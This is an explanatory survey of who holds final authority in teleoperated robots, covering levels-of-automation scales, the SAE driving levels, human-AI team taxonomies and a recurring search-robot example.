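# Locus of control in human-robot teams: who holds final authority in teleoperation

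## What it means to hold control of a remote robot

Teleoperation is the operation of a robot from a distance, usually through video and a control device such as a joystick. People use it in places they cannot safely go, such as collapsed buildings, space or a plant full of explosive gas. Older remote machines did only what the operator commanded. Many newer ones can also plan a route, steer round an obstacle or keep their balance without a command. Designers therefore have to decide whose command the motors follow when the operator's conflicts with the software's. Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have written about this problem, but they do not always mean the same thing by "control" and "authority".

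### A search robot in a damaged building

Suppose an operator outside a damaged building guides a wheeled robot through it to look for a victim. One side of the screen shows video from the robot's camera, and the other shows a map that the software draws from laser measurements as the robot moves. The operator can drive with a joypad, or click a point on the map and let the robot plan a path and drive there itself. In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) simulated a robot of this kind and had 20 people take it to a victim and back.

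Now let the robot stop halfway to the clicked point, because its laser has measured something across the corridor. On the video the operator sees a sheet of plastic hanging from the ceiling, thinks the robot can push through it, and presses the joypad forward. Real software does make such mistakes. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tele-Traversability*, a survey of how robots and their operators judge terrain, note that methods based on shape can take a bush for an obstacle. Four questions about this moment are worth keeping apart:

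1. Who is moving the robot now?
2. Who may change that?
3. Whose command prevails if the two conflict?
4. Who answers for the result?

The software was moving the robot until the stop. Designers choose who may switch control between the operator and the software, and Chiou and colleagues tested two arrangements. Ten participants had a robot on which only the operator could switch between joypad and self-driving, by pressing a button. For the other ten, the software could also switch at any moment if the robot's motion fell too far short of a route planner's prediction. Chiou and colleagues describe a robot with that power as essentially a peer of the operator, with equal authority.

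But equal authority to switch does not determine whose command prevails. If the operator takes over to push through the plastic and the software takes the robot back a second later, a further rule has to decide who keeps control, and that rule could favor either one. In safeguarded teleoperation, as Feng and colleagues call it, the robot checks each command against its own sensor readings and suppresses the hazardous ones. Systems differ in whether the operator can override the suppression.

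Suppose finally that the operator gets the robot through the plastic and it falls down an open stairwell on the other side. The operator was at the controls, but somebody else sent the robot in, a manufacturer wrote the software, and an employer decided how much training operators get. Any of them might have to answer for the fall.

### Control, authority, ability and responsibility

*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) defines control of a situation as having enough influence on it that it develops, or stays, the way one prefers. This is stricter than everyday usage, in which whoever holds the joypad "has control". Under the paper's definition, an operator whose commands arrive too late to stop the robot from hitting a wall has influence over the robot but does not control it.

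*Control authority* is the right to have one's command take effect at a given moment. *Final authority* is the right to prevail when the operator's command and the robot's choice conflict. Different parties can easily hold the two at the same time. For example, while the robot drives to a point the operator clicked, its software has control authority, but the operator can keep final authority throughout by having an override button, even if nobody presses it.

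*Ability* is having the means and skill to see what is going on, choose a suitable action and carry it out in the time available. It varies during a mission, and Chiou and colleagues varied it deliberately. For 30 seconds in each run, they gave participants a puzzle about rotated shapes, to simulate a rescue worker breaking off to tell the team where a victim is lying. For another 30 seconds, they added noise to the laser readings, which made the robot's own navigation worse. Each run therefore had a period that favoured the software and one that favoured the operator, and any fixed grant of control authority seems unlikely to have suited both.

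*Responsibility* is the duty a person takes on before an event and the obligation to answer for the outcome afterward. A person can remain responsible after losing the ability to control the robot, though theories of responsibility differ on when that is fair.

All of these can lie with different people even when the robot decides nothing. After a fire at a German chemical plant in November 2024, a damaged reactor was found to contain an explosive, shock-sensitive gas. Lichtenfeld, Bark and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from the Field*, report that a task force steered a robot to the reactor from more than 200 metres away and opened a valve to let inert gas in. The Technical University of Darmstadt operated the robot. A member of the plant's crisis team watched the camera images with the operators, confirmed that they had found the right reactor and helped them work out which valve to open.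 The regional emergency services led the task force, and the mission plan came from a meeting with the company's crisis managers. The robot's research software played no part, because it needed a Wi-Fi link that the team could not set up in time. If the operators had opened the wrong valve, they would have done so partly on the plant's advice and in an operation led by the emergency services.

"The human" in "the human has final authority" is often several people. *Joint Decision-Making in Robot Teleoperation* (2025) reports that robotic search and rescue usually requires two or more operators per robot. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (Zhou, Twardy and colleagues, 2026), a focus-group study with eight police officers in Virginia, cites earlier research in which search teams shared decision authority instead of leaving it to a single commander. Sharing authority may work well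 when people can talk by radio, but a designer who adds an override button must specify who can press it.

### Two meanings of "locus of control"

In engineering, the locus of control is where decision authority lies: with the human, with the robot, or shared between them. In *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, Inagaki (1995) acknowledges that the field considers the principle that "a human locus of control is required" essential, but argues against sticking to it. The argument rests on a probabilistic analysis of a person supervising a large, complex system with the help of computerised warnings. When the analysis allows for the supervisor distrusting the warnings or misreading the situation, a fixed division between person and computer is no longer wise, and the division should change with circumstances. Inagaki and Sheridan similarly hold that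 whether the human must have final authority in driving depends on the context, because people have limited capabilities and because authority is linked to responsibility.

Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, use "locus" in the same sense. They study creative work with AI, such as writing and design, but their distinction between the locus of authority, its dynamics (how it shifts over time) and its granularity (the level of detail at which someone exercises it) also applies to robots. When the operator of the search robot clicks a point on the map, the operator chooses the destination and the software chooses every turn of the wheels. Calling this "human control" without naming the level leaves out the software's decisions.

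Psychologists use the term "locus of control" differently, for a personality trait that Julian Rotter described in *Generalized expectancies for internal versus external control of reinforcement* (1966). People with an internal locus of control believe that what happens to them depends mainly on their own actions. People with an external one attribute it to luck, fate or powerful others. According to UBC Sauder's *Internal-External Scale (I-E Scale)*, Rotter's questionnaire has 29 items, each of which forces a choice between two statements. One item includes the statement that many of the unhappy things in people's lives are partly due to bad luck.

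Research on robots uses "locus of control" in both senses, which makes the literature harder to search. Chiou and colleagues use the phrase in their title to mean the trait, but the two robots they compared differ in who has the authority to switch. A person with a strongly internal trait can end up supervising a robot that makes nearly all the decisions, and researchers have measured how such people fare. From here on, "locus of control" means where decision authority lies, and "trait locus of control" means the psychological trait.

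### Four ways to divide the driving

In **direct teleoperation**, the operator commands every movement and the robot makes no decisions of its own. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) includes the instructions given to participants before they operated a robot arm. The instructions for direct teleoperation tell participants that they have full control and are responsible for completing the entire task. The instructions for an assisted mode, in which a software "copilot" corrects their movements, tell them to concentrate on the coarse motions and leave the local corrections to the copilot, but include no equivalent statement about responsibility.

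In **supervisory control**, the robot acts by itself while a person sets goals, watches and can step in. Clicking on the search robot's map is a small example.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan defined the other two arrangements, and Inagaki (2003) restates his definitions in *Adaptive Automation*. In **shared control**, the human and the computer work on the same function at the same time, as they would if the operator steered the search robot with the joypad while its software adjusted each command to avoid the walls. In **traded control**, the human and the computer take turns performing the function. The joypad button on the search robot switches control between them. Inagaki adds that trading always requires a decision about when to hand over control, and considers who makes that decision to be one of the most crucial issues in the field.

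Feng and colleagues treat such modes as points on a continuum, and real systems often mix them. For example, *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes recent humanoid robots whose movements are guided by a person while onboard software keeps them upright. The operator does more than supervise, but the robot would presumably fall if the operator had to control everything, including its balance.

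None of the four names indicates who has final authority. Two people may both be called supervisors, even though one can stop the robot outright and the other can only send it a new goal and wait.

### Why distance makes it harder

A person standing in the corridor could lift the plastic, look behind it and, if need be, grab the robot. The operator outside has only a picture and a joypad, and both work over a link with a delay.

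*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) traces the delay through the whole control loop: the operator gives a command, the robot carries it out, the video comes back and the operator adjusts. The network, signal filters, the robot's mechanical response and the camera each add to the delay. As it grows, operators can no longer tell where the robot is at that instant. They overshoot, wait for the video to catch up and steer back, which hurts fine work most.

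In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had ten volunteers drive a simulated robot along a route with a joystick while their commands were delayed by 0 to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, volunteers drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. On both measures, the first statistically significant drop in performance between neighbouring steps came between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Brain activity changed earlier, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. These figures are a rough guide at best, since the study used only ten young volunteers and one simulated course. A robot moving at one metre per second travels another 30 centimetres before a stop command delayed by 300 milliseconds reaches it, which may be all the room there is in a narrow corridor. Software on the robot does not have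 to wait for the link, which is a reason to let it make the quick decisions even where the operator has final authority over the slow ones.

The operator's limited view is the other difficulty. According to *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence for Navigation* (2026), an operator with partial remote views has to judge clearance, track the route, find targets and work out how each camera view relates to the robot's body. A bystander would do most of this at a glance. In disaster drills that Zhou and colleagues cite, responders often spent disproportionate time working out the robot's state and surroundings. At the chemical plant, the operators had three camera views, poor light and a diagram of the robot's joints. A drone was meant to give them another angle, but its radio signal did not reach far enough into the building. They needed about ten minutes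 for a short approach to the valve. Lichtenfeld and colleagues think that sending the robot to a point on a map would have been particularly useful there, since everyone already knew where the reactor was.

Delay and a poor view also make it hard to tell whether the operator or the robot is right. Feng and colleagues point out that the operator judges the ground from incomplete and late pictures, while the robot's estimate comes from sensors on the spot. Operators may refuse ground that the software rates as passable, or rely on their experience and drive on against a warning. In the corridor, the laser detected a wall where the operator saw plastic, and no one outside the building can tell which is right. Feng and colleagues propose that designers ask whether operator and robot agree that the ground is passable, as well as whether the robot can physically cross it. This seems useful to measure,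 since a disagreement is at least a reason to slow down and look again. It can't replace a check on the ground itself, because the operator's picture comes from the robot's own camera. If the sensors miss a hazard such as a stairwell, the operator may miss it too, and both will judge the ground passable.

A right to intervene is also less useful when commands have to travel over a communication link. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* cites work arguing that meaningful human control requires operators to understand the robot's behaviour and remain able to step in, and finds that nobody has yet worked out how to guarantee this in time for networked fleets of humanoids. At the plant, steel-reinforced brick walls badly weakened the radio signal, and the team had to put two repeaters on neighbouring roofs to keep the connection. If such a link fails completely, the operator can no longer control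 the robot, which will do whatever its designers chose beforehand for that case.

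## Scales that rank how much a robot decides

To describe how much a robot may decide by itself, engineers often start from the ten levels that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978. Later researchers split the list by function and rewrote it for robots, and the car industry has its own scale. Some critics think the whole idea of levels is a mistake. A level can show whether a robot needs approval before it acts, but often doesn't specify whose command prevails in a conflict.

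### Ten levels from undersea work

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote undersea vehicles, especially their arms and sensors. Divers were reaching depths where the work was too dangerous, and many had died in the North Sea. Remote vehicles could go deeper, but their arms were clumsy, murky water obscured their cameras' view, and their signals were delayed. Nobody could yet build a robot to do such work alone, so they wanted to add modest computer help to machines that people controlled. The levels in their scale describe how much help the computer gives.

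In a thesis project at the same laboratory, for example, the operator of an undersea arm could record the movements for unscrewing a nut and dropping it in a box, then replay them with one button. The operator could take back control at once by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

Most people know the ten levels from a shortened version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, reproduce. In paraphrase:

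1. The computer gives no help, and the human decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. The computer gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the human.
8. The computer acts, and informs the human only if asked.
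9. The computer acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. The computer decides everything and ignores the human.

Up to level 5, nothing happens unless the human wants it to. Suppose the search robot from the damaged building plans a detour round the hanging plastic. At level 5 it waits for the operator's approval. At level 6 it sets off unless the operator objects in time, so an operator who is busy on the radio has in effect agreed. It also sets off if the link fails, whereas at level 5 it would stay where it is. At level 7 the operator learns of the detour after the robot has started, and has lost final authority over that decision.

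A veto's usefulness depends on how much time the operator has to use it. If the robot allows one second and messages take 300 milliseconds each way, the operator has 400 milliseconds to read the notice, judge the route and press a button, which is barely enough time to react. The 1978 wording of level 6 required the computer to inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it", but the shortened list has only a "restricted time to veto", which could be any length.

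The original table also had a narrower scope than its later uses suggest. As Johnson and colleagues point out, its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". An operator may well be able to stop a level 7 robot's next step, even though it is too late to prevent the last one. Labeling an entire robot "level 7" therefore does little to establish who has final authority over its mission. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the level descriptions "more seriously than were expected".

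### A separate level for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, kept the idea of levels but stopped giving a system only one. They distinguished four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. A system can have a high level on one and a low level on another. A rough rating of the search robot looks like this:

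| Function | Operator drives with the joypad | Robot drives to a clicked point |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the laser scans without a command | High: the laser scans without a command |
| Analysing it | Fairly high: software draws the map, the operator interprets the video | Fairly high: software draws the map, the operator interprets the video |
| Deciding | Low: the operator chooses every turn | Mixed: the operator chooses the destination, software chooses the route |
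| Acting | Low: the wheels follow the joypad | High: software drives the wheels |

Averaging either column would give roughly "medium", which doesn't show what the operator controls. Pressing the button that switches modes changes only the last two rows. This matters when the robot mistakes plastic for a wall, because the error is in the analysis. An operator who takes over the driving still has the faulty map on the screen and may steer around a wall that does not exist.

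Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to choose the levels first by their effect on the people using the system, then by the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action. For air traffic control, they accepted a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information. For high-risk decisions, they suggested that the computer only recommend an option (level 4). In effect, they advised that controllers keep final authority over risky decisions while relying on a computer for much of their information about the traffic.

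### Finding a robot's level

*Toward a Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) presents a scale for robots, which move through the world as well as process information about it. The designer first asks what task the robot is to do, how serious a mistake would be and how complicated the surroundings are. The designer then decides how much of the sensing, planning and acting the robot should do. The answers lead to one of ten levels, from manual operation to full autonomy. Last, the designer considers how that level will affect matters such as trust and the operator's awareness of the situation.

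When the operator drives the search robot with the joypad, the robot is near the bottom of this scale. If its software also steers it away from walls, it rises to "assisted teleoperation", the third level. If the operator clicks a destination and the robot senses, plans and drives by itself, it fits "executive control", the eighth. If the operator also watches continuously and can override the robot, it fits "supervisory control", the ninth, as well. Of these two levels, only the ninth includes a human override in its description, so a higher level does not necessarily mean less authority for the operator.

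Beer, Fisk and Rogers also call two of their middle levels "shared control", meaning that the robot does the task and a person helps when it has difficulty. Sheridan used the term for a person and a robot working at the same time. Anyone comparing robots across papers has to check which sense each paper uses.

The word "autonomy" has the same problem. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers from four publications in the field. In 238 of them, the word was only a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and about three quarters of those meant that the robot runs without a human operator. Kim and colleagues distinguish six forms:

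- **Operational autonomy** is how little a human operator is involved while the robot runs.
- **Intentional autonomy** is how far the robot works toward a goal that it represents internally.
- **Shared autonomy** is how far operator and robot are both intentionally involved.
- **Non-deterministic autonomy** is how much of the robot's behaviour nobody specified before it started.
- **Cognitive autonomy** is how far the robot takes cognitive actions, such as making decisions or moral judgements.
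- **Physical autonomy** is how far the robot takes physical action, which depends on such things as its freedom to move and its energy supply.

The first two forms vary independently, but most scales treat them as shares of a fixed total, so if the operator's share is 90 percent, the robot's must be 10. Kim and colleagues object with two cases that have no sensible place on a single line from "human" to "robot". A swarm of drones can keep its operator busy while the drones themselves do a great deal, and a robot that wanders at random has neither an operator nor a goal.

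The fourth form involves people who may be nowhere near the robot when it runs. A programmer might tell one robot to go forward one metre, turn left and go forward another metre, but leave a second robot to find its own way to a goal. If both run without an operator, a scale of operator involvement would rate them the same, even though the programmer made every decision for the first robot in advance. If someone has since moved a cabinet into its path, the first robot still follows its instructions, and nobody is there to reconsider them. Kim and colleagues admit they do not know how to measure this form. Counting the "if" statements in the code is one possibility, but the code would still determine what the robot does in a given situation.

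They also report that only one of the 500 papers used a robot's ability to disregard human commands. Although the field has paid a lot of attention to how much operators do, it has apparently paid very little to robots that can refuse commands.

### Driving levels and the fallback

The car industry's scale, SAE J3016 from the engineering body SAE International, describes duties instead of a general amount of autonomy. The first duty is the driving task, which means steering, controlling speed and watching the road from moment to moment. The second is the fallback, which is what has to happen when the automation fails or meets conditions it cannot handle.

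| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who provides the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human | Human |
| 1 | Human, while the system either steers or controls speed | Human |
| 2 | System steers and controls speed, human watches the road | Human |
| 3 | System, in limited conditions | Human, when the system asks |
| 4 | System, in limited conditions | System |
| 5 | System, wherever a human could drive | System |

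SAE International clarified the difference between Levels 3 and 4 in its 2021 revision because it had caused confusion (*SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation*, 2021). At both levels the car does all the driving, but the person in a Level 3 car must be ready to take over, while a Level 4 car must reach a safe state without help. By analogy, a search robot that stops safely when its link fails provides its own fallback, even if it is very bad at finding victims.

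Under the standard, a Level 3 system gives up control immediately when the user asks for it. Level 4 and 5 systems may delay, for example because a sudden handover would be dangerous. So at these levels the software can prevail over the user, at least for a while.

A vehicle's level of driving automation does not cover every conflict between the driver and the vehicle. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) notes that vehicles at any level may also have crash avoidance systems that intervene. A Level 1 car could therefore brake when its driver does not want it to. A buyer who knew that the driver is responsible for the driving task would still not know whether pressing the accelerator cancels the braking.

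### The case against levels

Johnson and colleagues think that levels are the wrong starting point for designing a team of people and machines. They separate autonomy into *self-sufficiency*, the ability to do a task without help, and *self-directedness*, freedom from outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner is self-sufficient when it cleans a room alone. A robot that can do every part of a task, but looks for options, chooses one and acts only when a human asks it to, is completely self-sufficient and not at all self-directed. Johnson and colleagues put it at level 6, using a slightly altered version of that level, which makes it look about half autonomous.

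The order of the levels is doubtful too. If the human has no other way to learn what the options are, a computer that filters them may already have made the decision, even though it seems to have less power than one that chooses between them. For example, the search robot could offer two detours and leave out the corridor behind the plastic because its map wrongly shows a wall there. The operator would still have the formal right to choose, but only between the two detours.

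Their main complaint is that levels treat autonomy as a quantity to divide between human and machine, as if one could hand over part of a task and leave the rest unchanged. If a designer lets a computer select an action without waiting for the human to request it, the level goes up. But the human has lost an opportunity to direct the computer and may no longer see the options it rejected, and the new level reflects neither loss. Similarly, after clicking a destination, the operator of the search robot has less steering to do but now has to anticipate a route and check a map.

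Levels also encourage designers to think of work as a sequence of separate steps. Level 6 requires the human to watch and judge while the computer acts. It implies that the human can stop the action, but the 1978 list of functions, which includes requesting options and approving an action, has no function for stopping one.

Some of these objections apply more to the shortened list than to the original. The 1978 table had separate columns for human and computer, with arrows showing how each one's actions depended on the other's, and later authors dropped them. Johnson and colleagues argue from examples and report no experiment, so their essay does not show that teams designed without levels perform better. Their examples do show that two systems with the same level can give their operators very different powers.

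### Analysing who needs what from whom

They propose asking instead what each party needs from the other. Three years later, *Coactive Design* (Johnson et al.) set out a method for this, called interdependence analysis. The designer breaks the task into steps and lists the abilities that each step requires. Then, for each possible division of roles, the designer assesses who can perform each step and who could support the performer.

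Some of the resulting relationships are *hard*, meaning that the task cannot go ahead without them. Others are *soft*, meaning that the performer could manage alone but would do better with a warning or a suggestion. Relationships can also create new needs. For example, a blind person relies on a guide dog to see the way, and the dog then relies on the person to indicate where to go.

Finally, the designer works out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct in each other. A simplified analysis of the search robot at the plastic sheet might look like this:

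| Step | Robot's ability | Operator's ability | What the design should provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect something in the corridor | Good, with the laser | Can help, using the video | A mark on the map where the robot detected it |
| Tell plastic from a wall | Poor | Good, if the picture is clear | A way for the operator to correct the map |
| Plan a route | Good | Can suggest a better one | A display of the route before the robot moves |
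| Drive through | Good, once the map is right | Fair, because of the delay | A clear sign of who is driving, and a stop command |
| Check the floor beyond | Poor, because plastic blocks the laser | Poor, because plastic blocks the camera | A second view, or a very slow advance |

The second row is a hard relationship if the robot is to drive through by itself, because someone must first correct its map. Without a tool for correcting the map, the operator can overrule the robot only by switching to the joypad, which gives up the robot's better driving to make up for its poorer perception. The third row is soft. In the last row, neither party can see the open stairwell, so transferring authority between them would not help at any level from 1 to 10.

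Some evidence suggests that real teams run into such gaps. Johnson et al. cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007) of scientists working with a robot in a desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out their commands and wondered why it had made certain decisions. They also could not exert authority over actions that only the robot could perform.

The method takes more work on a real mission, which has many more than five steps, because the designer must consider several divisions of roles for each one. The entries are also judgements, and a designer who overrates the laser will leave out support that the robot needs. The table also doesn't specify whose command takes priority when both parties can act. In the fourth row, for example, the robot and the operator can both drive, so the designer still has to choose between them.

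### Why levels remain in use

Levels are useful for such a choice. A buyer can write into a contract that a robot must not open any valve until the operator approves. This requirement applies level 5 to one named step, and a tester can check it in an afternoon. An interdependence table would be much harder to write as a requirement, because most of it describes what would help.

Regulators also need categories that apply to many products. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, the US Department of Transportation used J3016's six levels in its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy*. The distinction between Levels 3 and 4 is useful to regulators because, unlike a rating of "60 percent autonomous", it identifies who must act when the automation cannot continue.

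Researchers have also defended levels. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) responds to doubts about their value in design and argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can address some of these doubts. *The 4D LINT Model of Function Allocation* keeps the division between human and computer as one dimension and adds three more: whether control is local or remote, how many agents hold it, and how the arrangement changes over time. These dimensions suit teleoperation, where several people may share control from different places. Taxonomies of whole teams also address this kind of shared control.

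The objections apply more strongly to a single number for a whole robot than to a level for one named action, which is closer to what the 1978 table described. Even a level for one action can only assign authority. A level 5 rule at the German chemical plant, for example, would not have helped the operators find the correct valve.

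## Taxonomies of human-AI teams and where they place authority

A team taxonomy describes a team on several dimensions, whereas a scale places it at one point on a line. The dimensions include how much the members depend on each other, whether they could swap roles, who leads, and who talks to whom. Authority is only one of them, so two teams can have the same leader and still work very differently.

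In *A Taxonomy for Improving Dialog*, Hooper, Duffy and colleagues (2015) developed a simple version for software agents that rates four properties separately. Directability is how much an outside party can change what the agent does. Observability is how well an outside party can tell what the agent is doing, and transparency is how well they can learn why. Agility is how well and how quickly the agent responds to new inputs. When the search robot stops at the plastic sheet, the operator can see that it has stopped and can send it elsewhere, but may not know why it stopped. Such a robot would presumably rate high on directability and observability and low on transparency, a combination that a single level of autonomy can't represent.

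### Five kinds of human-AI team

Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, borrowed their dimensions from psychologists who classify teams of people. They searched for papers with "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, kept the 53 that reported experiments involving an AI, and coded the 54 studies in them. They grouped the studies by four dimensions:

- Interdependence is sequential if one member acts and then the other, reciprocal if two members go back and forth, and intensive if everyone works together as a unit. In a fourth kind, pooled, members contribute without interacting.
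- Roles are functional if the members could not swap them, and divisional if each member could do every part of the task.
- Leadership is designated if one member leads throughout, temporary if it rotates, and distributed if several members lead at once. A manager outside the team can also lead it.
- Communication is a chain if it runs up and down a hierarchy, a star if everyone talks freely, and hub-and-wheel if it passes through one central member.

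Studies with the same four codes formed a cluster. Five clusters contained at least three studies each:

| Type | Studies | Members | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistant | 18 | One human, one AI | The human, who makes the final decision |
| Ad hoc dependency | 11 | Three or more | Several members at once, each for their own part |
| Ad hoc forced dependency | 6 | One human, one AI | One member throughout, typically the human |
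| Paired equanimity | 4 | One human, one AI | Both at once |
| Group equanimity | 3 | Three or more | All at once |

The AI assistant type makes up about a third of the studies. In one of them, an AI suggests what a picture shows, such as a golf ball or a breed of dog, and a person then decides. The person could do the task alone, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to explain how the AI in such a team is more than a tool.

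In ad hoc dependency teams, members have different jobs and depend on each other. For example, an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer fly a simulated mission to photograph targets, and each leads in their own job. Coding this leadership as "distributed" doesn't specify who prevails if the pilot thinks the navigator's route is unsafe.

A forced dependency team has only two members, and usually neither can finish the task alone. In a cooking game, for example, the human and the AI can each reach only part of the kitchen, and the human gives the instructions. Hughes and Habli use "equanimity" for teams whose members all have the same role. For example, in a football game played with cars, either partner can take the ball at any time. In a quiz, three or four people and an AI each propose an answer and then try to agree on one.

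Across all 54 studies, including those outside the five types, 29 had one designated leader, 22 had distributed leadership and 3 had rotating leadership. People managed others in 20 studies, and an AI did so in 2. An AI advised others in 32 studies, and people did so in 4. Research on human-AI teams is therefore largely about AI that gives advice and people who decide whether to take it.

None of the studies had a leader outside the team. This is a gap for rescue work, where an incident commander may direct a robot's operators without being one of them. The emergency services had roughly this position at the German chemical plant.

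### How far this applies to robots

Hughes and Habli's list of settings includes no physical robots. They count 29 experiments or simulations, 17 commercial games, 6 games or platforms that researchers built for the purpose, and 2 pieces of coursework. Robots are absent partly because the search would have missed papers that used only the term "human-robot teams". The one-third figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often people make the final decision in teams with robots.

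Final authority is also much easier to exercise when nothing happens until the person decides. Someone labelling pictures can think about the AI's suggestion for a minute, but a robot may be moving while its operator thinks. A person can also correct a wrong label, but may be unable to reach a robot that has fallen down a stairwell.

Even within simulated search and rescue, the classification varies. Three of the studies pair one human with one AI in a rescue:

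- In one, an AI flies a drone that looks for hostages and marks places on a map, and the human can take control of the drone. This is a forced dependency team, and the closest of the three to the search robot.
- In another, the AI's robot clears rubble and enters buildings while the human treats victims. Hughes and Habli coded the leadership as distributed, and the study fits none of the five types.
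- They put the remaining study in the AI assistant type.

Hughes and Habli argue that a finding about leadership in one type of team is unlikely to transfer to another. If they are right, a designer who reads that "human-AI teams" do better with shared leadership should first check which type the researchers studied. The types are somewhat uncertain, because only one of the two authors did the coding and had to reinterpret some categories that psychologists had made for people.

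### What engineers require of robot teammates

In *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements into 6 categories and 21 subcategories. They collected the requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the standards body ISO. Each requirement is a statement of what a system must do, for example that a robot shall notify its operator when a safety-critical operation changes mode.

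| Category | Requirements | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | 56 | The robot's status, its data, notices of mode changes |
| Control and coordination | 59 | Who does what, and at which level of automation |
| Communication and decision support | 100 | Recommendations, explanations, alerts |
| Safety and risk mitigation | 61 | Protective stops, recovery from failure, overrides |
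| Team performance monitoring | 9 | Checks on how the human is doing |
| Team capabilities and authority | 76 | What the robot can do, what the human must know or avoid |

They then marked each subcategory as human-led, robot-led or shared, and gave many of them more than one mark. Only 53 requirements are in subcategories marked only as human-led. These include restarting the robot after an emergency stop, changing its configuration and choosing its level of automation. Another 104 are in subcategories marked only as robot-led, and the remaining 204 are in subcategories with a mixture of marks.

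The 104 "robot-led" requirements mostly give the robot duties rather than authority. Of these, 77 require it to keep people informed, for example of its battery level or the reasons for its advice, and another 9 require it to monitor the human's performance. Only the other 18, on protective actions such as stopping, let the robot do something the operator might not want.

### Authority during a mission and authority by design

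Mavridou and colleagues distinguish runtime authority, which humans and robots allocate while they work, from structural authority, the limits that designers set beforehand. When the operator of the search robot presses the joypad button, control passes to the operator at runtime. But the designers had already decided whether to include a button and whether the software could block the handover. An operator can change the allocation in a second but can do almost nothing about the design. Final authority is mostly structural because it depends on what happens when the human and the robot conflict.

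The taxonomy places runtime authority under "control and coordination" and structural authority under "team capabilities and authority". The second category is supposed to guarantee that humans keep ultimate authority, but its 76 requirements are mainly about what the robot can do, such as how accurate its sensors are. The 11 requirements on overriding the robot or shutting it down are under safety. Anyone using the taxonomy to check who has final authority over a robot would need to look at both the authority and safety categories.

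Five experts reviewed Mavridou and colleagues' taxonomy: two academics, two people from large robotics companies and one from a space agency. They objected that many of the requirements assume control flows mainly from human to robot. They said the robot sometimes has to guide the human or even temporarily supersede the human's actions, especially when there is an error, uncertainty or little time. Mavridou and colleagues agree and describe control as a two-way exchange.

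If the search robot's laser could detect the stairwell, most people would want the robot to refuse a command to drive over the edge. But with the same power, it would also block an operator who is right about the plastic sheet. The experts' objection is a good reason for designers to state when the robot may overrule the operator, but it doesn't show that the robot should do so often. The requirements also come largely from aerospace and industrial robotics, which are heavily regulated, so the human-led marks may reflect what regulators require more than what works best.

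Mavridou and colleagues then tried the taxonomy on another 448 requirements from 19 other sources, and 412 of them fitted an existing subcategory. Only 4 concerned overriding the robot or shutting it down, and none of those were among the 61 requirements for emergency response. Those 61 came from just four sources, whose authors may have taken a stop button for granted, so the omission doesn't mean that rescue robots lack one. But a buyer who copied those requirements into a contract would not have specified who can stop the robot.

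### When the hierarchy changes

Hughes and Habli's codes describe a team at one moment, but rescue teams often change during a mission. In *A Taxonomy for Characterizing Modes of Interactions in Goal-driven, Human-robot Teams*, Parashar, Sanneman and colleagues (2020) consider soldiers, drones and ground robots searching an unfamiliar building. Debris and opponents may force them to change the plan, the team members may never have worked together, and the hierarchy may shift during the search.

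Parashar and colleagues start with the task, the team and the environment, which the designer mostly has to accept. The designer then chooses how the members will work together, including their roles. A person may be the robot's supervisor, operator, mechanic, peer or bystander. The hierarchy can be fixed or fluid, and decisions can be centralised in one member, distributed among several, or a hybrid. These last two choices are separate, so a team with a fixed hierarchy could always have the same three members decide together, while a team with a fluid one could have a single decision-maker who changes over time.

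The level of autonomy comes last and depends on everything else. Parashar and colleagues also assign a level to the human members. An operator who can see the whole scene can work fairly independently, while one with a partial view may need to rely on teammates for information. If smoke filled the corridor, the search robot's operator would become less autonomous, even if the software and the chain of command stayed the same.

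This seems a sensible order for thinking about a design, but Parashar and colleagues give no rule for deriving a level from the other factors. Two designers could therefore agree on every factor and still choose different levels. The clearest priority the paper sets is that human safety should outweigh mission success.

In *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, Holter and El-Assady (2024) deal with changes in authority more directly. They use "agency" to mean having control and the responsibility to make decisions. They ask whether the human, the AI or both can have agency, and whether the designers decided in advance who has it when or the human and AI negotiate this as they work. A car that a person drives in the city and software drives on the highway has a predetermined allocation. Negotiation is more flexible, but designers still have to set its terms beforehand.

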